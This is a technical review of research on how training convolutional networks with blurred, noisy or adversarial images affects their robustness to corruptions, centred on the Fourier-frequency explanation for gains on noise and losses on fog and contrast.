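Another result counts against that argument. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks from random weights on both sharp images and images with Gaussian blur, which is the same in every direction. The networks became much better at classifying images with motion blur, as well as defocus, glass and zoom blur. So training on Gaussian blur doesn't always hurt performance on motion blur.

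Jang and Tong trained for 70 passes, while Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned for three. The 2016 test also used a mild motion blur, which lowered the original network's accuracy by less than 8 points, so there was little to gain from learning to use coarse shapes and more to lose from neglecting detail. With a heavier motion blur, the gain might well outweigh the loss, but the 2016 paper does not test the fine-tuned networks on one.

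### Specialists and mixed training

The network trained only on heavy defocus scores 88.4% on heavy defocus, compared with 87.0% for the network trained on sharp images and four disk sizes. This 1.4-point gain comes with a 74-point loss on sharp images. Adding sharp images to the heavy-defocus training set recovers all of that loss and lowers the score on heavy defocus by only half a point.

Mixed training also compares well with removing the blur first. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a leading deblurring method the exact kernel and ran the original network on the sharpened images, which took about four minutes per image. The original network scored 87.0% on a subset of the heavy-defocus test, while the network trained on the four disk sizes scored 87.2% on the same images without sharpening.

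Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) found the same pattern with Gaussian blur in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained AlexNet on 16 broad classes, with eight runs for each training regime. Networks trained only on images blurred at σ = 4 pixels did well only near that strength. Those trained on an even mix of sharp and blurred images did well over a wide range of strengths, including some they had never seen, and came close to the accuracy of 170 people recruited online.

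*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies the share of blurred training images from 0 to 100%. With no blurred images in training, accuracy under a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 pixels is about 20%. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raises it above 80%. Accuracy on clean images falls as the share of blurred images and the strength of the blur increase.

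One reason training on a mixture reduces accuracy so little may be that the network uses the same features for sharp and blurred images. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that, after mixed training, a network's internal responses to a sharp photograph and its defocused copy still differed in the early layers but were similar in the last ones. They show this for only one photograph, so the evidence is weak. Yoshihara and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a network on only sharp, or only blurred, images of one class and on both kinds of images of the other classes. The robustness learned from the other classes carried over to that class, which would be hard to explain if the network processed sharp and blurred images separately.

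Because babies see poorly at first, several groups have asked whether networks would also benefit from starting with blurred images. Yoshihara and colleagues reduced the blur step by step and used only sharp images for the last 20 of 60 passes through the training data. Their networks were barely more robust to blur than those trained on sharp images throughout. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019), 250 passes on blurred images followed by 500 on a mixture produced a worse network than the 500 mixed passes alone. Blurred images seem to help mainly when they stay in the training set until the end.

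### Effects on corruptions other than blur

Jang and Tong trained networks with two amounts of blur and tested them on all 19 corruption types of ImageNet-C. In "weak-blur" training, 69% of images were sharp and most of the others had a blur of σ = 1 pixel, roughly the defocus people experience in everyday tasks. "Strong-blur" training used σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often. They report statistically significant gains on 14 of the 19 types. Strong blur gave large gains on all four kinds of noise and also helped with JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic transformation. It did not help with contrast, saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. Weak blur gave smaller gains in many cases but raised accuracy on every type.

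The gains on noise conflict with earlier experiments by Dodge and Karam, and later by Gao and colleagues, which found almost no transfer from blur to noise. Both groups fine-tuned their networks, whereas Jang and Tong started from random weights. Jang and Tong measured which stripe patterns their networks responded to most, and found that blur training had shifted the strongest responses from fine stripes to broad ones. A short round of fine-tuning may not change a network that much. But training from scratch isn't sufficient, since the blur-trained network of Geirhos and colleagues still scored close to chance on uniform noise, although that noise was very strong.

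The networks of Müller and colleagues also improved on noise, fog and contrast, whereas training on strong blur did not help Jang and Tong's networks on fog or contrast. Müller and colleagues used a gentler form of training that blended each blurred image with its original, which keeps some of the fine detail. Their result would fit the wider gains from weak blur. The gains varied widely between networks. ResNet101, which had the highest accuracy on clean images, gained 18 points on disk blur but less than 2 on Gaussian noise, fog or contrast. Apart from the blur, these networks trained without data augmentation (random edits that add variety to the training images), so some of the gains in the weaker networks may come from the added variety rather than from the blur itself.

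Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found narrower benefits. They imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25 with three changes to the training images: blur that fades, colour that strengthens, and a filter that removes the image's weakest frequencies and gradually restores them, to imitate a baby's poor sensitivity to contrast. Blur or colour alone helped mainly with blurs, especially motion and defocus, and with JPEG compression, but did little for noise or weather. The contrast filter produced most of the wider gains. Because the blur faded during training, this is a weaker test of blur than Jang and Tong's and may understate the benefits of a permanent mixture.

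These studies also tested whether blur makes networks recognise objects more as people do. A common test uses pictures that combine one object's outline with another's surface texture, such as a bottle covered in clock faces. Adults go by the outline about 96% of the time. Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks did so more than 60% of the time, far more than their standard networks. The blur-trained networks also better predicted activity in the early visual areas of human and monkey brains. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, fading blur alone raised the share of outline-based choices only from 34% to 41%, compared with 73% for the contrast filter alone. Yoshihara and colleagues also found only a slight shift towards outlines with their even mix of sharp and blurred images.

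Yoshihara and colleagues also tested images reduced to a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Mixed training helped over a broader range of bands than the other regimes did, but it had little effect when only fine detail remained. People recognised those images much better than any of the networks did.

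## The frequency explanation for gains on noise and losses on fog and contrast

Adding blurred images to the training set usually does little harm to a network's accuracy on other corruptions, but adding Gaussian noise can reduce it a great deal. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, which tested a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with more filters per layer than usual, on CIFAR-10-C. At the strongest loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the standard model and 19.4% for the one trained with Gaussian noise, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

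They also tested a network trained adversarially. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed images. This is meant to help the network resist deliberate attempts to fool it, and it doesn't involve fog or contrast. Even so, accuracy at the strongest loss of contrast fell to 55.3%.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For both noise-trained networks, every training image had added noise, with σ drawn at random between zero and the maximum shown.

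| Tested on | Standard model | Adversarial training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, severity 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 | 36.5 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Fog, severity 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Fog, severity 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 52.0 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

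The milder noise training lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points at severity 1, but by far more at severity 5. Averaged over all the corruptions, though, it raised accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, and adversarial training raised it to 80.9%.

It is less odd than it looks that two such different methods have similar effects. For a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is flat. If noise of standard deviation σ makes the classifier wrong a fraction μ of the time on some image, the nearest misclassified image lies at a distance of

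$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and distance means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, also called the norm of the change. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies much further away, at 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, because the image has 3,072 pixel values. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this relationship. Pushing the boundary away from the training images therefore helps against both random noise and deliberate attacks.

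This argument doesn't explain the losses on fog and contrast, which the earlier paper left for later work. Yin and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that paper, proposed an explanation the same year. They suggested that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which are what fog and loss of contrast change most.

### Images as sums of waves

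The two-dimensional Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. For one colour channel of $N$ by $N$ pixels,

$$X[m,n] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A[i,j]\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(im+jn)}{N} + \varphi[i,j]\right).$$

$m$ and $n$ are the pixel's row and column, and $i$ and $j$ are the numbers of times the wave repeats down and across the image. $A$ is the strength of each wave and $\varphi$ is its sideways shift. In a 32-pixel image, $i$ and $j$ run from −16 to 15. The wave with $i = j = 0$ is a flat patch at the average brightness. With $i = 0$, brightness rises and falls once from left to right when $j = 1$, and alternates between light and dark at every pixel when $j = −16$.

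The chart of $A$ over all $i$ and $j$ is the image's spectrum, and $A^2$ is the energy at each frequency. The energies add up to the sum of the squared pixel values (times a constant), so we can measure what share of an image, or of a change to an image, lies at high frequencies. In photographs, most of the energy lies at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The small remainder comes from edges, textures and film grain.

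Networks can classify images using either end of the frequency spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy was above 30% even with most of the high frequencies removed, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour. It was about 50% with the low frequencies removed, which left only detail that people can barely see. Training could therefore shift a network's reliance from one end of the spectrum to the other.

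### The spectrum of a corruption

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies each corruption changes. They subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one to get the corruption delta, $C(X) - X$, took its Fourier transform, and averaged the strength at each frequency over the CIFAR-10 validation images, corrupted at severity 3.

Gaussian noise is white noise, meaning that its spectrum is flat. Its pixel values are independent of one another, so the expected energy is $N^2\sigma^2$ at every frequency. Yin and colleagues still call it a high-frequency corruption because they use "high" and "low" relative to photographs, which have very little energy at high frequencies.

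Many blurs also have a high-frequency delta because they remove fine detail, but papers label them differently. Gao and colleagues call Gaussian blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because low frequencies remain in a blurred image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) follows Yin and colleagues in grouping blur with noise. The deltas of fog and contrast lie mostly at low frequencies.

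To put a number on this, Yin and colleagues computed the share of the delta's energy that survives a high-pass filter $H$:

$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

The filter keeps a square of 27 by 27 frequencies centred on the highest one and sets the others to zero. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and the square contains 729 of them. White noise has the same expected energy at each frequency, so its high-frequency share is 729/1,024, or about 71%.

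The filter is a little crude because it drops any wave for which either $i$ or $j$ lies between −2 and 2, including very fine stripes that run exactly vertically or horizontally. Only 25 of the 295 frequencies it drops are low in both directions. This crudeness probably matters little for ranking corruptions from mostly low to mostly high frequency.

They then plotted a network's change in accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption against the corruption's high-frequency share. The fitted line slopes upwards for both the noise-trained and the adversarially trained network, from losses at the low-frequency end to gains at the high-frequency end. This is a correlation over 15 corruptions, but three are noises and five are blurs, so there are fewer than 15 independent points. The low end also depends heavily on fog and contrast, the two corruptions the explanation was meant to account for. The experiments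 that manipulate frequency directly are better evidence.

### Why loss of contrast and fog are low-frequency

For contrast, the spectrum follows from the definition. In the code of YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original benchmark code, the contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the image's mean μ by a factor $c$:

$$C(X) = c\,(X - \mu) + \mu.$$

Subtracting $X$ gives the delta:

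$$C(X) - X = -(1 - c)(X - \mu).$$

The contrast delta is the image minus its average brightness, multiplied by $-(1-c)$. Scaling an image scales its Fourier transform by the same factor, so the delta's spectrum has the same shape as the image's at every frequency except zero. Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, so most of the delta's is too. Severity doesn't change the delta's high-frequency share. On CIFAR-10-C, $c$ falls from 0.75 at severity 1 to 0.15 at severity 5, but the factor $(1-c)^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that share and cancels out.

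Fog is partly a loss of contrast too. The code adds a random cloud pattern $P$, with values from 0 to 1, and then rescales the result so that it fits the image's original range. If $m$ is the image's brightest value and $c$ is now the amount of fog,

$$C(X) = \frac{m}{m + c}\,(X + cP).$$

At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, $c$ is 1.5, so an image that contains pure white ($m = 1$) keeps only 1/2.5 = 40% of its original contrast under the haze. The haze is also mostly low-frequency. The algorithm first sets brightness at widely spaced points and then fills in the gaps. Each time it halves the spacing, it cuts the size of the random variation by a factor of 9 at the mildest severity and about 3 at the strongest.

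Severity 3 of the contrast corruption also leaves 40% of the contrast, which allows a rough comparison with fog in Ford and colleagues' results. The network trained on the milder noise is 30 points worse than the standard model at that severity, and 39 points worse at the strongest fog, which adds haze to a similar loss of contrast. Much of the damage under fog may therefore come from the loss of contrast, with the haze adding some more, so the two corruptions are not really independent tests of the explanation.

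### Why noise favours low frequencies

A linear model shows how noise training could produce this preference. Suppose that a photograph contributes average energy $S$ at some frequency and noise contributes σ². The model sees the two added together and multiplies what it sees by a weight $w$ to estimate the clean signal. If signal and noise are unrelated, its expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 S + w^2\sigma^2.$$

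The first term is the signal that the weight throws away and the second is the noise that it lets through. The best weight is where the derivative is zero:

$$-2(1-w)S + 2w\sigma^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}.$$

This rule is called the Wiener filter in signal processing. If a low frequency has signal energy 100, a high frequency has signal energy 1, and both have noise energy 4, the best weights are 100/104 ≈ 0.96 and 1/5 = 0.20. Without noise, both weights would be 1. The same amount of noise exceeds only the weaker signal, so the model keeps nearly all of the broad shading and discards four-fifths of the fine detail.

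The example is only a guide, because an image classifier is not linear and has to name the object rather than restore the picture. The example also doesn't quite predict that fog will do more harm after noise training. Haze that shifts the low-frequency signal by 10 units shifts the model's estimate by 10 without noise training and by 9.6 with it. Any added harm would have to come from the balance between the low and high frequencies. Noise training raises the low frequency's share of the total weight from 50% to 83%, so a classifier working from these estimates has less intact detail with which to correct misleading shading.

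Reducing contrast weakens every frequency by the same factor, so a linear classifier's preference for low frequencies would not by itself make the loss of contrast more harmful. A noise-trained network may also learn to treat anything fainter than the noise as noise, though Yin and colleagues do not test this. At the strongest contrast loss on CIFAR-10-C, the remaining signal has 0.15² = 2.25% of its original energy. In the example above, the low-frequency signal's energy falls from 100 to 2.25, which is below the noise energy of 4. The network might then ignore the broad shading as well, leaving almost nothing to classify the image by.

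### Disturbing one frequency at a time

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test image:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

$U_{i,j}$ is a wave of frequency $(i, j)$ with a norm of 1, $r$ is +1 or −1 at random, and $v$ sets the strength. They did this separately in each colour channel, measured the error rate, and repeated the test for other values of $i$ and $j$. A Fourier heat map is a grid coloured by these error rates, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

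On CIFAR-10 they used $v = 4$ and 1,000 random test images. A norm of 4 spread over a 32 by 32 channel typically changes each pixel by 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet they used $v = 15.7$ and the whole validation set. This changes each pixel by only about 0.07 in images 224 pixels wide, but waves of this strength can reduce accuracy to below 30%.

The standard model made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. On CIFAR-10, noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies, but they also shrank the small region of low error at the centre of the map. Yin and colleagues describe this shrinkage as subtle, and it is much smaller than the gain at higher frequencies. Noise training had the same two effects on ImageNet.

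The loss was clearer when they used noise instead of single waves. They generated Gaussian noise, kept only the frequencies inside a square around the lowest or highest frequency, and scaled the result to a norm of 8 in each channel. Because the total strength is fixed, any difference in accuracy must come from where in the spectrum the noise lies. With the narrowest low-frequency band they report, a 3 by 3 square, the standard model's error rate was less than half that of either other network. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better than the standard model.

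Noise training gives no protection at these low frequencies because only a little of the white noise lies there. At the strongest noise in training, with σ = 0.1, the nine frequencies of the 3 by 3 square together have a typical norm of 0.1 × √9 = 0.3, compared with 8 in the test, so training includes almost no large low-frequency disturbances. For the error rate to rise, the network must also have come to depend more on these frequencies, as Yin and colleagues argue.

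This is the most convincing of their tests for the low end of the spectrum, because every disturbance is additive noise and only its frequency changes. Additive noise still differs from fog, however, and when they trained a network on noise with the spectrum of the fog corruption, its accuracy on the benchmark's fog images fell.

### Filters in front of the network

If reliance on low frequencies causes both the gains and the losses, making a network rely on them should produce both without any noise in training. Yin and colleagues trained networks with a fixed filter that removed some frequencies from the input before the first layer. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter kept the 15 by 15 lowest frequencies, 22% of the total, and the high-pass filter kept the 31 by 31 highest.

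The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in percent, averaged over the five severities. The noise-trained network had a σ of up to 0.1.

| Tested on | Standard model | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
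| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 64.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
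| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

Noise training raises accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points and lowers it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. The low-pass filter moves all three in the same directions, and accounts for roughly half of the loss on both fog and contrast, but only 7 points of the gain on shot noise. The filter removes 78% of the energy of white noise, but the network still performs poorly on the noise that remains. So noise training evidently does more than make a network ignore fine detail. It presumably also improves the network's ability to recognise objects despite the remaining noise at lower frequencies.

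On every type of blur, by contrast, the low-pass filter helps more than noise training, which worsens performance by one point on defocus blur and nearly 4 on motion blur. A network that never receives high frequencies loses little when blur removes them. Noisy training images still contain sharp edges, so a noise-trained network may still use some of them.

The contrast results also depend considerably on the baseline. Yin and colleagues' standard model averages 82.3% on contrast, while Ford and colleagues report 92.2% for the same kind of network. Both papers report 77.0% for the adversarially trained model, so adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast by 15 points in Ford and colleagues' paper and by 5 in Yin and colleagues'. Noise training lowers it by much more in both papers, by 33 and 25 points.

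The filters give a clearer result on ImageNet-C, where the training noise had a σ of up to 0.4 and the low-pass filter kept 45 by 45 frequencies, 4% of the total for an image 224 pixels wide.

| Tested on | Standard model | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
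| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Noise training adds 25 points on Gaussian noise but subtracts 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. Ford and colleagues found smaller losses of 6 points each on fog and contrast with Inception v3, another convolutional network. In both papers, the fog and contrast images came directly from the corruption code instead of the benchmark's JPEG files, and this affects the results.

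The high-pass filter reverses the pattern on ImageNet-C, as the frequency explanation predicts. Accuracy rises by 7 points on fog and 5 on contrast, and falls on noise and blur. On CIFAR-10-C, the same kind of filter lowers accuracy on everything, though by less on fog and contrast than on noise.

These high-pass filters are mild. Keeping 31 of 32 frequencies in each direction, or 223 of 224, removes only the waves that are constant down the image or across it. This is the same as subtracting each pixel's row average and column average, then adding back the average of the whole image. Doing so must remove some of the haze from a foggy picture, so part of the 7-point gain may come from cleaner input rather than from the network learning to use finer detail. The low-pass filter similarly removes some of the noise from noisy images, so its losses on fog and contrast are more informative than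 its gains on noise.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarially trained ImageNet networks lose much more accuracy on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues tested two networks trained by other groups, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 with an added layer to remove noise from its internal features. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent.

| Tested on | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
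|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

Some of this is a general loss of accuracy. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for a standard one. But that loss of about 15 points is too small to account for the 40-point drop on fog. They also found losses on fog and contrast in AlexNet after universal adversarial training, which uses a single change designed to fool the network on many images at once. Accuracy fell from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast.

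Yin and colleagues have some evidence that adversarial training shifts a network's weak points towards low frequencies. They used a standard attack to find small image changes that fooled their CIFAR-10 networks, and computed the spectra of those changes. For the standard model, the changes were spread evenly over all frequencies, like white noise. For the adversarially trained network, they were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum similar to that of photographs. If the easiest way to fool such a network is to alter an image's broad shading, it makes sense that fog would fool it too.

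The ImageNet results support the frequency explanation for losses on fog and contrast, but not for gains on noise and blur. A network that relies on low frequencies should do better on noise and blur, but neither network improved on Gaussian noise, and both lost about half their accuracy on defocus blur. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training had improved accuracy on noise and barely changed it on defocus blur.

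### Later tests of the same idea

Frequency is now one of several competing explanations for corruption robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* lists it alongside networks' preference for texture over shape and the thickness of the boundaries between classes. It also notes that large evaluations have contradicted several assumptions about such preferences. Two recent studies give fairly good support to the more specific idea that a network is most easily disturbed at the frequencies it relies on.

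*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the band-limited noise test on two sizes of InternVL3, a model that takes both images and text. The study measures the model's sensitivity to patterns at each spatial frequency, then adds noise centred on one frequency at a time. Classification accuracy fell most when the noise was centred on the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive.

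Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied networks that rely on low frequencies even though they were not trained on noise. They trained a ResNet-50 on images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and fabrics. The network based most of its decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though finer detail predicted the class better. Fog at severity 1 cut accuracy by up to 70%, while Gaussian blur at the same severity made little difference. On CIFAR-10, where the network used a wider range of frequencies, fog did much less harm.

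When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy under fog improved by up to 40%. They filtered the test images after adding the fog, so some of the improvement may come from removing fog, as with the high-pass filter. Filtering can't explain the difference between fog and blur in the unfiltered networks.

In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers without labels on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then trained a simple classifier on the features. In one experiment, they used half-size images for the first three-quarters of training and full-size images after that. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast and from 47.1% to 48.2% on fog, but fell by 1 to 3 points on all four noises. They conclude that seeing fine detail late in training made the network rely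 on it more, which would be the same tradeoff in reverse. However, the differences are small, and the ordinary network trained for 250 passes through the data, while the other trained for 200.

In another experiment, they added Gaussian noise to a single random square of each training image. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%, a gain of 27 points, close to the 25 that Yin and colleagues found on ImageNet-C with noise over the whole image. Accuracy also rose slightly on fog, from 38.4% to 40.2%, and on contrast, from 45.8% to 47.8%. Zhang and colleagues describe noise patches as pushing the network towards low frequencies, but if that were the main effect, accuracy on fog and contrast should have fallen. More likely, the clean part of each image still rewards the network for using fine detail, so it learns to cope with noise while still using that detail.

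## Where the frequency explanation fails

If noise training works by preparing a network for disturbances at the frequencies where noise lies, then noise concentrated at low frequencies should prepare it for fog. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found the opposite. They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each frequency on average. They then built "fog noise" by adding up waves of random strength, with the same typical strength as fog at each frequency:

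$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} \varepsilon_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad \varepsilon_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{i,j}^2).$$

$U_{i,j}$ is the same unit wave as in the heat maps, and $\sigma_{i,j}$ is fog's typical strength at frequency $(i,j)$. They trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on the benchmark's fog. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
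|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The loss on fog grows from 5 points at the mildest severity to 28 at the strongest. The heat map shows that the training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves, as intended, yet the network became worse at handling fog, which consists largely of the same waves. This result is awkward for the frequency explanation because heat maps are a large part of the evidence for it.

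### What an average spectrum leaves out

The spectrum that Yin and colleagues matched gives the typical strength of each wave but not its phase, the sideways shift that determines where waves reinforce or cancel one another. For example, changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image from black (0) to white (1) is a change with a norm of 1 and equal energy at every frequency. Gaussian noise with σ = 1/32 also has a typical norm of 1 and, on average, equal energy at every frequency. Only the phases distinguish the single white dot from the noise, which appears as faint grain over the whole image.

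An average spectrum also leaves out how the change depends on the picture. If an image contains pure white, the benchmark's fog formula amounts to a weighted average of the picture $X$ and a cloud pattern $P$:

$$C(X) = (1-a)\,X + a\,P, \qquad C(X) - X = a\,(P - X).$$

At the strongest severity on CIFAR-10-C, $a$ is 0.6. The delta contains both the cloud and a negative copy of the picture, and the negative copy makes the picture fade. Averaging the strength of the delta over many images discards the copy's minus sign and its match with each picture. Fog noise therefore puts random clouds over a picture that keeps its full contrast.

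The missing fade probably matters more than the phases, because the cloud pattern is already random. A network trained on fog noise must recognize objects through strong, misleading shading, which it can do by using finer detail. In the actual fog corruption at the highest severity, that detail has only 40% of its usual contrast. This would explain why the losses grow with severity, but it is inferred from the formula, and Yin and colleagues did not test it.

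### Low frequencies may be harder to ignore

Yin and colleagues suggest a different reason. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones. They point to their filtering experiments, in which accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

In the linear model from the previous section, cutting a frequency's weight to 0.20 takes noise with four times the signal's energy. The noise energy would have to be 4 for a high frequency with signal energy 1, and 400 for a low frequency with signal energy 100. In the low-frequency case, the model then discards most of the picture.

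This asymmetry is a good reason to expect low-frequency noise training to hurt performance, but it explains the fog result less convincingly. If the only problem were that low frequencies are hard to ignore, the training should have had little effect on the heat map, yet the heat map shows that the network did learn to tolerate low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues offer the asymmetry as a hypothesis and conclude that the link between frequency and robustness is strongest for high-frequency corruptions.

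### Loss of contrast affects every frequency equally

Contrast raises a problem with the term "low-frequency" itself. What follows is reasoning from the definition of the corruption rather than an experimental result.

Reducing contrast weakens broad shading and fine texture by the same factor $c$ (0.15 at the strongest severity on CIFAR-10-C). The difference between the corrupted and original images is mostly low-frequency only because the original image is mostly low-frequency. The label "low-frequency" therefore describes where the largest absolute change lies, but doesn't identify which information was lost.

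Reducing contrast to 0.15 of its original level removes very little information. Dividing by 0.15 would restore the image apart from rounding, which leaves about 38 of 256 brightness levels. If a network doesn't respond to signals below some fixed strength, it loses the weakest frequency components first as contrast falls, and these mostly carry fine detail. For such a network, loss of contrast is closer to a high-frequency corruption.

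One could instead divide the delta's energy at each frequency by the picture's energy at the same frequency. For contrast, this ratio is $(1-c)^2$ at every frequency except zero. For white noise, it rises steeply with frequency because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. By this measure, contrast is neither a low- nor a high-frequency corruption, so the frequency explanation makes no clear prediction about it. Yet in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, noise training reduces accuracy more on contrast than on any other corruption.

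### Two noises with nearly the same spectrum

Salt-and-pepper noise causes a similar difficulty, which also follows from simple algebra. Suppose that each pixel, with value $x$ between 0 and 1, turns black or white with probability $p$, and that both colours are equally likely. The average new value is

$$(1-p)\,x + \frac{p}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + (1-p)\left(x - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

On average, then, salt-and-pepper noise reduces contrast to a share $1-p$ of its original value, around middle grey. What remains is random error with a mean of zero and a variance of

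$$\frac{p}{4} + p(1-p)\left(x-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The errors in different pixels are independent, so their expected spectrum is flat, like that of uniform or Gaussian noise.

Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on either salt-and-pepper or uniform noise did not prepare it for the other, though the two look similar. The images started at 30% contrast. Salt-and-pepper noise with $p = 0.2$ lowers that to 24% on average and adds error with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with about 0.20 for the uniform noise. The drop in contrast is small, so it is unlikely to explain why accuracy on the unfamiliar noise was close to chance.

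The remaining difference lies in the individual pixel values. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise can learn to ignore black and white pixels and rely on the others, but this fails under uniform noise, which alters every pixel. A simple averaging filter would not have this problem, because its expected squared error depends only on the average change and the spectrum of the noise, so the networks evidently did something less linear. Transfer between noises with similar spectra can still occur. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 54% to 83%.

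It may help to separate what a corruption does to the picture from what it adds. The table ignores clipping at black and white.

| Corruption | Effect on the picture's own waves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or uniform noise | None | Noise with a flat spectrum |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | All shrink equally, on average | Noise with a flat spectrum |
| Loss of contrast | All except average brightness shrink equally | Nothing |
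| Fog | All shrink equally | Mostly low-frequency haze |
| Fog noise | None | Mostly low-frequency noise |
| Gaussian blur | Fine waves shrink most | Nothing |

A single spectrum of the delta combines the information in these two columns. Fog and fog noise match in the last column but differ in the middle one, while fog and loss of contrast have most of the middle column in common.

### Training on contrast instead of low-frequency noise

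Saikia, Schmid and Brox responded to the fog-noise result in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021). They took a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it for 15 epochs on reduced contrast, a low-frequency corruption. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, and clean accuracy did not change. They concluded that low-frequency training can help with other low-frequency corruptions after all.

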